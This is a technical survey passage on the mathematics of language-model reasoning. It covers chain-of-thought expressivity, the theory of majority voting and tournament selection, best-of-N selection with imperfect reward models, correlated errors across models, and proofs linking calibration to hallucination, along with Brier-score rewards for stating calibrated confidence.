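For instance, with 100 unknown coefficients, 200 examples in the prompt and noise-free training tasks, the formula gives a threshold of about 350 training tasks, below which long chains eventually do harm. With 50 examples in the prompt and 1,000 training tasks, the error falls to about 56% of its starting value and stays there, since the prompt doesn't contain enough information. The formula is exact only in the limit of many coefficients. Takanami and Pehlevan derived it with random-matrix methods and found the same qualitative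 behaviour in experiments with ordinary attention.

### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Length was also a problem for larger trained models. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, with proofs in the formal language Lean. They fine-tuned some existing language models to write a proof before judging a statement true or false, and others to judge it directly. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

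The results depended on a task's breadth (the number of different statements of a given size) and its depth (the number of proof steps). Models that wrote proofs generally did better on two broad and relatively shallow families of statements, while the direct models did better on two narrow families. One of the narrow families consists of versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two), and these can require exponentially long proofs. On this family, a direct model with seven billion parameters was up to 50 percentage points more accurate than its proof-writing counterpart.

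When the proof-writing models finished, they generally made fewer wrong judgments. Their main weakness on deep tasks was that they often failed to reach a verdict. Errors may also accumulate from step to step in long texts.

The other narrow family only requires checking whether a given proposition occurs in a list. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that some transformer can do this with a chain of moderate length, so the failure probably comes from what the model learned in training. Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a much simpler task that they could analyse mathematically, but they do not claim that it explains the language models' behaviour. They also warn that models trained on supplied proofs may differ from those that learn to write their own chains through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

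### From existing weights to trained weights

Write $\hat\theta$ for the weights of a particular trained model, with $F^*(x)$ again the right answer to question x. An expressivity theorem proves the statement on the left, while a guarantee about the model would require the one on the right:

$$\exists\,\theta\ \ \forall x:\ F_\theta(x)=F^*(x)\qquad\qquad \forall x:\ F_{\hat\theta}(x)=F^*(x).$$

A proof that some weights let a transformer solve a problem does not imply that training will find them. Impossibility results do carry over to trained models, because a proof that no weights can solve a problem also covers the trained weights, as long as the model fits the theorem's assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise note that their upper bounds limit what transformers can learn, but that their constructions do not show that transformers can learn to use the extra steps.

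*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) trained 12-layer transformers on facts about invented people and objects, and on multi-step questions about some of them. It then tested the models on multi-step questions about others. On questions that required following two relations in sequence, such as finding the city of a person's employer, models with a chain of thought scored 100% and direct models scored 0%. On questions that required finding the one item that met two conditions, models with a chain of thought scored 1%, although 93% of their intermediate steps were correct. All these models scored 100% on questions about the items used in the multi-step training questions.

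The failure does not contradict the theorem of Joshi and colleagues, which covers only new questions from the training distribution. Applying the theorem to a real reasoning model would require showing that a single rule that the model can represent produced the training chains, that training found weights that reproduce all of them, and that there were enough examples. Human writing is unlikely to meet the first condition. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers provides no reference chains, so the better bound for observed chains does not apply.

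The alternative is to prove something about the trained weights directly. For parity on eight bits, a computer can test all 256 inputs. For 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$, so a proof would have to proceed step by step. It would have to show that attention fetches the right bit at every position, whatever the other bits are, and that the network correctly handles all four combinations of running total and next bit, allowing for rounding errors and the way the model picks each token. Then, if every total so far is right, the next one is too. By induction, the final answer would be correct for all strings of up to 100 bits, but the proof would not cover longer strings.

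Parity has an exact rule for the next token, but nobody has written one down for most questions in ordinary language. A proof of this kind for those questions would first need a formal definition of an acceptable step.

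## Sampling many chains and choosing an answer

Theorems can cover a wrapper that treats the model as a black box with a fixed probability for each possible answer, even without a formal definition of an acceptable step. The most common wrapper, self-consistency, samples many chains of thought for the same question and returns the most frequent final answer. It has a finite-sample guarantee on every question where the right answer is the model's most likely one.

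### The majority-vote bound

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and a particular wrong answer with a smaller probability q. Score each sample +1 for the right answer, −1 for that wrong answer and 0 for anything else. The wrong answer ties or wins among n independent samples exactly when the total score is zero or below, although the expected total is n(p − q). Each score lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

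$$\Pr[\text{the wrong answer ties or wins}]\;\le\;e^{-n(p-q)^2/2}.$$

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the bound is 13.5% for 100 samples and about 0.005% for 500. It is loose, since the actual probability with 100 samples is about 1.3%. If there are several wrong answers, the chance that any of them ties or wins is at most the sum of their bounds. The right answer can win without a majority. For example, if it has a probability of 20% and no wrong answer has more than 10%, it wins in the long run.

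If p and q are swapped, so that the right answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong one 0.5, the same formula shows that the right answer ties or wins among 500 samples with probability at most 0.005%. The vote now converges on the wrong answer just as surely as it did on the right one. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) mentions a closer case, with the right answer at 45% and a wrong one at 46%. After 1,000 samples the right answer still wins more than a third of the time, but its chance of winning falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

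It is easy to make samples independent, because the weights and the question stay the same and each sample can use fresh random numbers. The harder problem is that p exceeds q on only some questions, and usually nobody knows which. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 70% of questions. On the rest it is right 20% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its overall accuracy is 69%. As the number of samples grows, voting moves accuracy toward 100% on the first group and toward zero on the second, so overall accuracy approaches 70%. Treating all samples as independent draws with 69% accuracy would wrongly predict that it approaches 100%.

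Researchers often describe this problem as correlated errors, because across the whole set of questions, one wrong sample makes another wrong sample on the same question more likely. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the effective number of votes as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. In the example above, ρ is about 0.48, so the limit is about two votes. A natural remedy is to give the voters different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that this did not work on competition mathematics.

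The second group of questions can be large. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that, for the two small models tested in that study, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions. Average accuracy could still have risen, since a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* also tested two methods that needed little computation and used the first few samples to decide which questions to vote on, but neither prevented the harm.

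### Knockout tournaments

A rare correct answer can still win if the selection method compares solutions instead of counting answers. In the knockout algorithm of Chen and colleagues, the model writes N candidate solutions, including the reasoning. The algorithm then pairs the candidates at random, and the model compares the two solutions in each pair K times. The candidate that wins more comparisons advances, with ties broken at random, and the rounds repeat until one candidate remains.

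The guarantee has two assumptions about the question. The model must produce a correct solution with some probability $p_{\text{gen}}$ above zero. And for every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, it must prefer the correct one with probability at least $p_{\text{comp}}$, which must exceed one half. Then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong final answer}]\;\le\;(1-p_{\text{gen}})^N+\lceil\log_2N\rceil\,e^{-2K(p_{\text{comp}}-0.5)^2}.$$

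The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. If at least one is, some correct candidate must win at most $\log_2 N$ rounds, and the second term adds up the chances that it loses to an incorrect opponent in each round. Suppose the model solves the problem 10% of the time and compares candidates correctly 70% of the time. With 64 candidates and 100 comparisons per pair, the bound on the chance of failure is about 0.3%, and the procedure makes 6,364 calls to the model. A majority vote on the same problem would converge on a wrong answer if the model gave any one wrong answer 20% of the time.

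A second theorem keeps K fixed and increases only N. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a candidate is correct after i rounds, and let c be the probability that a correct candidate beats an incorrect one. The winner of the next match is correct if both candidates are, or if only one is and it wins, so

$$p_{i+1}=p_i^2+2p_i(1-p_i)\,c .$$

Suppose again that each candidate has a 10% chance of being correct, and that a comparison between a correct and an incorrect candidate has a 70% chance of picking the correct one. If each pair is compared once, the final answer is correct with probability 50% for 64 candidates, 85% for 1,024 and 99% for 65,536.

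Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm with far fewer comparisons than the first theorem requires, usually four per pair. At four per pair and 64 candidates, the second term of the bound is at least 0.81 even if the model makes every comparison correctly. Accuracy on GPQA still rose from 45% to 55% as N grew to 64 for a mixture of two models with about 70 billion parameters each. On the Diamond subset, the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. For the mixture, a tournament of eight candidates, which takes about 40 calls, beat a majority vote over 64 samples. The exception was Llama 3.1, with which the tournament didn't consistently beat voting.

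Accuracy stopped well short of 100% because many problems violate the assumptions. Chen and colleagues used an earlier run to select problems that seemed to satisfy both assumptions, then ran the algorithm on them again. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% and then levelled off. They suggest that comparison helps most when the error is visible in the reasoning, as in engineering problems. If the model lacks a fact, as it may in philosophy questions, $p_{\text{comp}}$ can be close to one half or below it.

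One persuasive wrong solution is enough to break the assumption that $p_{\text{comp}}$ exceeds one half for every pair. Chen and colleagues therefore also propose a league, in which each candidate is compared with K random opponents and the one with the best average record wins. The league can still work when a correct solution loses to one particular wrong solution, but it requires some correct solutions to have a higher expected win rate than any incorrect one, by a margin Δ. If Δ is 0.2, their bound requires about 2,900 candidates and over eight million comparisons for a failure rate of 1%. The bound seems very conservative, because in their experiments with 16 candidates, accuracy stopped improving after about five opponents each.

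### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward

Developers also select answers with a reward model, a network that scores responses. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. If the scores were perfect, it would fail only when all N responses were wrong. A formal proof checker comes close to perfect scoring for questions that have a formal statement, but for most questions the scores contain errors.

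Suppose half of a model's responses are right and score 0.99, one in a thousand is wrong but persuasive and scores 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. The table shows how often best-of-N returns a right answer.

| Number of samples N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer returned | 50% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |

The reward model is nearly perfect on average, but a large sample will almost certainly include the rare response on which it is badly wrong.

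Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the base model's responses, and let true rewards lie between 0 and R. The bound limits regret in expected true reward against some better way of responding. It also depends on coverage, written C, which measures how rarely the base model produces the responses that the comparison method would give. If that method always gives a right answer, and the base model does so with probability p, then C can be as low as 1/p. Once N is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

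$$\frac{R\,C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon .$$

The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term rises because the error on returned responses can grow with N. Best-of-N returns one of its N samples, so its chance of returning any particular response is at most N times the base model's chance of producing it. The mean squared error over returned responses can therefore be up to N times ε², which makes the typical error up to √N times as large.

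The best choice of N makes the regret roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no N does better. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon/4$. If ε = 0.001, and we ignore C and the constants, the regret is 0.01 with the best N and the lower bound is 0.001, so another algorithm might do considerably better.

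Their correction, InferenceTimePessimism, gives up on always returning the top score. It returns response y with probability

$$\pi(y)\,\max\!\Bigl(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Bigr),$$

where π(y) is the base model's probability of producing y, $\hat r(y)$ is its score, β is a parameter that the user chooses, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high score can then multiply a response's probability only by a limited factor. In the example above with β = 0.1, the algorithm would return the persuasive wrong response about 0.2% of the time. More samples only make the algorithm follow this distribution more closely.

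Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting β to $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes each term equal to $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, which is the best possible up to a constant. Increasing N further never makes the bound worse. However, the user rarely knows ε or C, so they have to tune β by experiment.

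In one such experiment, the small model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 responses to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the corrected method with a well-chosen β raised it by 0.9%. With the larger reward models, both methods improved accuracy, and the difference between them was often not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because all their tasks scored answers as either right or wrong, where best-of-N is already close to optimal if N is well chosen.

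### Voting at every step of a long task

Choosing among complete answers doesn't help if the model almost never produces a correct one. Suppose a task has s steps, the model gets each step right with probability p independently of the others, and any error ruins the result. The model then completes the task correctly with probability $p^s$. With p = 0.99, this is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

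The formula is too pessimistic for text in which many tokens hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead considers errors at key tokens, where a chain of thought can go wrong. If a chain of 10,000 tokens had only 20 key tokens, and the model were right 99% of the time at each, the chain would succeed 82% of the time. But a chain with enough key tokens would still be likely to fail.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by voting at every step. Their system samples the next step repeatedly until one candidate is k votes ahead of every other, then moves on. They analyse the case in which each sample is correct with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong candidate.

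The chance that the right candidate wins has a simple formula. Take any series of votes that ends with the right candidate k ahead, and reverse every vote. The new series ends with the wrong candidate k ahead. The first series has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its reversal. The odds in favour of the right candidate are therefore $(p/(1-p))^k$ to 1, and all s steps succeed with probability

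$$\left(1+\Bigl(\frac{1-p}{p}\Bigr)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

When p = 0.99, raising the required lead k from 3 votes to 4 increases the probability that all of a million steps succeed from about 0.36 to 0.99. The average number of votes per step rises from about 3.1 to 4.1. Each additional vote in the required lead allows a task about 99 times as long at the same success rate, so the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

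Each call to the model has to cover only a few steps. If each call covered 1,000 steps, almost no call would be fully correct, and two calls would rarely agree. By the paper's formula, reaching the same lead in votes would cost about 23,000 times as much.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned one move and the resulting position. With k = 3, the system solved the puzzle without an error.

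This success does not show that the steps were equally reliable. One step took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. The system discards any response that is badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, since both are signs of confused reasoning. With a more lenient filter, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

A single bad step can make the method fail. Suppose that on one step of a million-step task, the model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. At k = 4, the right move wins the vote on that step only 16% of the time, so the whole task can succeed no more often than that. At k = 10, that limit falls to about 2%. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the number Meyerson and colleagues used to compare two runs, would have only about a 1% chance of including the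 bad step.

The theorem also assumes that someone has already split the task into steps. In the Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied both the steps and the strategy. They also tried a version in which the model proposes ways to split the problem and votes on them, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But voting would not correct a poor split if the model usually chose it over a good one.

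### Errors that models share

A vote among different models might avoid the mistakes that one model repeats. This works to some extent: in the knockout experiments, a mixture of two models did better than either model alone. But models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers. Replacing weak models with stronger ones may therefore make the remaining errors harder to outvote.

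In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for effective votes, the three models count as about 1.2 independent votes. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will both be too high if it doesn't happen.

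A majority vote over several runs of one model can be less accurate than a single run. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) took a majority vote over three runs of Gemini on questions about what a video implies but does not show. The vote scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single run, because two or more runs often made the same mistake about the scene.

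Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. Earlier comparisons could not isolate the effect of reasoning, because reasoning models are also trained differently from other models. His main experiment used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of thought from the same weights. He sampled eight answers to each problem and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. The rate also rose in all nine comparisons with enough data when he kept only the problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

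Yet reasoning did not make voting less useful overall. It also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes with stronger signs of confidence, such as a high probability for the answer's tokens. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a plain vote, which uses vote share as its only measure of confidence.

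### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra computation can also go into a single longer chain. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models short records of games with hidden rules and asked them to infer the rules. For example, a chess piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one such chess rule, models such as GPT-4o scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Most models scored above 90% on ordinary rules. Another model judged the answers, and all the models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap may not hold for current systems.

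Jin and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each reasoning step moves an estimate towards or away from the truth. If $e_k$ is the error after step k, then

$$e_k=(1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1}-\gamma_k\varepsilon_k ,$$

where $\alpha_k$ measures how well the step addresses the problem, $\gamma_k$ is the size of the revision and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. They state a theorem that the expected squared error falls to a minimum at some length and then rises. But if the average quality of the steps, the noise and the size of the revisions all stay constant, this equation makes the expected squared error move steadily in one direction. A fall followed by a rise requires something to change along the way, for instance later steps that address the problem less well. The equation therefore describes how overlong reasoning could do harm without establishing that real chains behave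 this way.

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measures when extra reasoning helps. It compares giving a four-billion-parameter model up to 4,096 tokens per problem with raising that limit and with adding a second call that checks the first answer.

| Benchmark | First attempt | Limit doubled to 8,192 tokens | Every answer checked | Right answers turned wrong by checking, as a share of all questions |
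|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.0% | 76.0% | 75.5% | 2.2% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 94.5% | 93.4% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5% | not reported | 72.3% | 5.9% |

Many failures on MATH-500 occurred because the model ran out of tokens, so a higher token limit helped a great deal. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, checking did more harm than good. Voting over five samples raised accuracy there to 78.4% but used about five times as many tokens.

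On GSM8K, the first attempt ran out of tokens on only 38 of 1,319 problems, and checking raised accuracy on those from 16% to 53%. On the other 1,281, where the model finished its reasoning, checking lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. Dip and colleagues therefore recommend first setting a suitable token limit, then checking only the answers that seem likely to benefit.

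## Training a reasoning model to state calibrated confidence

Checking only the doubtful answers requires a way to identify them, and the simplest is to have the model write a probability after each answer. Researchers have proved that certain training rewards are highest when these probabilities are accurate, but not that training reaches the highest reward. Each model's calibration therefore still has to be measured.

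### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(q, a) to a stated probability q, where the outcome a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rule is proper if stating the true probability p minimises the expected penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\,S(p,a)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\,S(q,a)\qquad\text{for every } q.$$

The Brier penalty (q − a)² is proper because its expected value is

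$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

and only the first term depends on q. The plain distance |q − a| is not proper. If p = 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4q, so a forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. The logarithmic penalty, which is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is proper. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model on a large body of text, uses a version of it called cross-entropy. The penalty there is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

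A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal for a forecaster who can state any probability on any question. But a trained model has to produce all its forecasts with one set of weights, and even the best available weights may produce miscalibrated forecasts.

### Why training on text can produce calibration

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half the points have label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. No S-shaped curve can follow these steps, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is badly miscalibrated, even though logistic regression can also produce a constant forecast of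 one half, which would be perfectly calibrated.

Logistic regression lacks the ability to correct its own output. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on a group of questions, and 70% of them are correct. Replacing every 90% with 70% lowers the average Brier penalty on that group from 0.25 to 0.21 and requires no knowledge of the questions. Błasiok and colleagues show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement, which they call post-processing, lowers its expected loss.

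Their main theorem is an approximate version. Let G be the largest reduction in expected Brier penalty from any post-processing whose adjustment changes no faster than the forecast itself. Let s be the smooth calibration error, the measure from the earlier section that ignores tiny differences between forecasts. Then

$$s^2\;\le\;G\;\le\;2s .$$

To prove the left side, let η be a gradual function of the forecast with values between −1 and 1, and suppose the average product of η and the forecast error is β. Adding βη to each forecast lowers the expected penalty by at least 2β² − β² = β², so G is at least β². If no gradual adjustment can lower the Brier penalty by more than 0.0001, then the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar theorem holds for cross-entropy, with the adjustments applied to the log odds.

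This is relevant to language models because a deep network can imitate a gradual adjustment with a few extra layers. If an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, training should already have found it. Błasiok and colleagues call this last step informal and speculative. They prove calibration for an idealised method that exactly minimises the loss plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity. If post-processing adds at most 1 to the complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses the same gap to prove bounds for another form of regularised training.

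The theorem requires a small gap on new data, not just on the training examples. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why earlier image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly, were poorly calibrated, while models trained on massive datasets tend to be better calibrated.

A model can predict the next token with calibrated confidence and still be miscalibrated about a whole answer, since the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the theory of calibration from tokens to the meaning of answers. It measures confidence by sampling answers, much as a majority vote does. It finds that base models, which have had only pretraining, are remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions by this measure.

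### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Calibration of this kind can force a model to make false claims. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. Suppose 20% of the training documents each state such a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. A classical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good implies that about 20% of new documents would state facts absent from the training data. A model that matches the statistics of real text must therefore make unseen claims about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these claims will be false, because the training data doesn't show which unseen claims are true and far more of the possible claims are false than true.

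The formal bound holds with probability at least 99% over training sets of n documents:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;M-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here M is the fraction of documents whose fact appears exactly once, F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of possible false ones. Kalai and Vempala assume error-free training data and, roughly, that no unseen claim is much more likely to be true than the others. The bound does not apply to arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules, and it is close to zero for facts that appear many times. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source of the documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia.

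Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a more general bound by treating the model as a classifier. Let 𝒱 be the set of valid texts and ℰ the set of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|ℰ|. Its test set is half real text and half errors picked uniformly at random, and r is its misclassification rate. Let δ be the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that the classifier accepts. Then

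$$\text{error rate of the model}\;\ge\;2r-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta .$$

In the proof, every error that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|ℰ| under the model, so the model produces accepted errors at least as often as the classifier accepts a random error. The model also produces rejected texts about as often as they occur in real text, to within δ. Rejected valid texts have a total probability of at most |𝒱|/|ℰ| under the model, so the rest of the rejected output consists of errors. Adding the accepted and rejected errors gives the bound, because r is the average of the classifier's two failure rates.

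Training tends to make δ small for the reason Błasiok and colleagues give. If δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a common factor and rescaling would lower the cross-entropy.

One version of the theorem covers questions that a model may answer with "I don't know". In the birthday example, each person has 364 wrong dates. Suppose δ = 0 and 20% of a billion training examples give the birthday of someone who appears only once. The base model must then answer at least 18.9% of questions wrongly, and some calibrated model gets about 20% wrong. With a million examples, the lower bound falls to 7.7%.

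Reasoning helps with some errors, such as miscounting letters, but it cannot reveal a person's birthday if the training data did not contain it. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one.

These theorems allow a system to avoid false statements entirely. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output does not resemble the training text, so δ is large. The theorems also allow calibrated *stated* confidence. A model could say that there is a 1 in 365 chance that someone's birthday is 7 March, which would be an odd but accurate statement.

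### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to be useful and accurate. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way that developers grade models. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mainly use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

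$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. In a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call a test with openly stated penalties an "open rubric".

A measurement from April 2026 suggests that guessing is still common. According to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, at 57%. But when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining, or about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would score well below the zero it would get by always abstaining. The blog calls this outcome structurally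 inevitable, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects that view because models can abstain. The test didn't collect probabilities, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 could have identified its doubtful answers.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward used in reinforcement learning. Their model writes a chain of thought and an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a probability q. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty,

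$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, it earns 0.91 when the answer is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.49. If it states 1, it earns 1 or −1, which averages 0.40. In general, the expected Brier penalty given earlier implies

$$\mathbb{E}R=p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2 .$$

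Both parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove follow from this formula. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p. That maximum is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The formula also favours a model that can distinguish easy questions from hard ones. If a model gets 90% of one half of the questions right and 30% of the other half, always stating its average of 60% is calibrated and earns an average reward of 0.36, but stating 90% on the first half and 30% on the second earns 0.45. The base-rate forecaster from the earlier weather example would therefore lose reward.

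Some other proper rules fail, including the logarithmic penalty. If it replaces the Brier penalty, an honest answer has a negative expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. The model would then do better to state zero confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task where a model had to predict the next of several random draws. With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34.4%. The collapse did not occur on a realistic question-answering task, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic penalty and 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

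The new reward can be derived from the confidence thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. If we multiply their score at threshold t by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If t is then picked at random between 0 and 1, a model that answers only when its stated confidence q exceeds t earns q − q²/2 on average if its answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. The rewards of Damani and colleagues are twice these amounts, so their method in effect tests the model at every threshold at once.

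The theorem treats correctness as random, although the uncertainty about a mathematics problem is logical. One can interpret p as the share of right answers among training questions the model cannot tell apart.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question normally requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both from two thirds of the examples so that many questions lacked the necessary information. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

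The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

| Training and prompting | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
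| Correctness reward, with prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Correctness reward, with separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier reward, without analysis of uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| Brier reward, with analysis of uncertainty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier reward reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets the error was still 0.21, which is less than half that of ordinary training but too large for a stated 80% to be reliable. The first row shows that a base model can be bad at stating its confidence in words, even though the theory of pretraining suggests that its sampling frequencies should be well calibrated.

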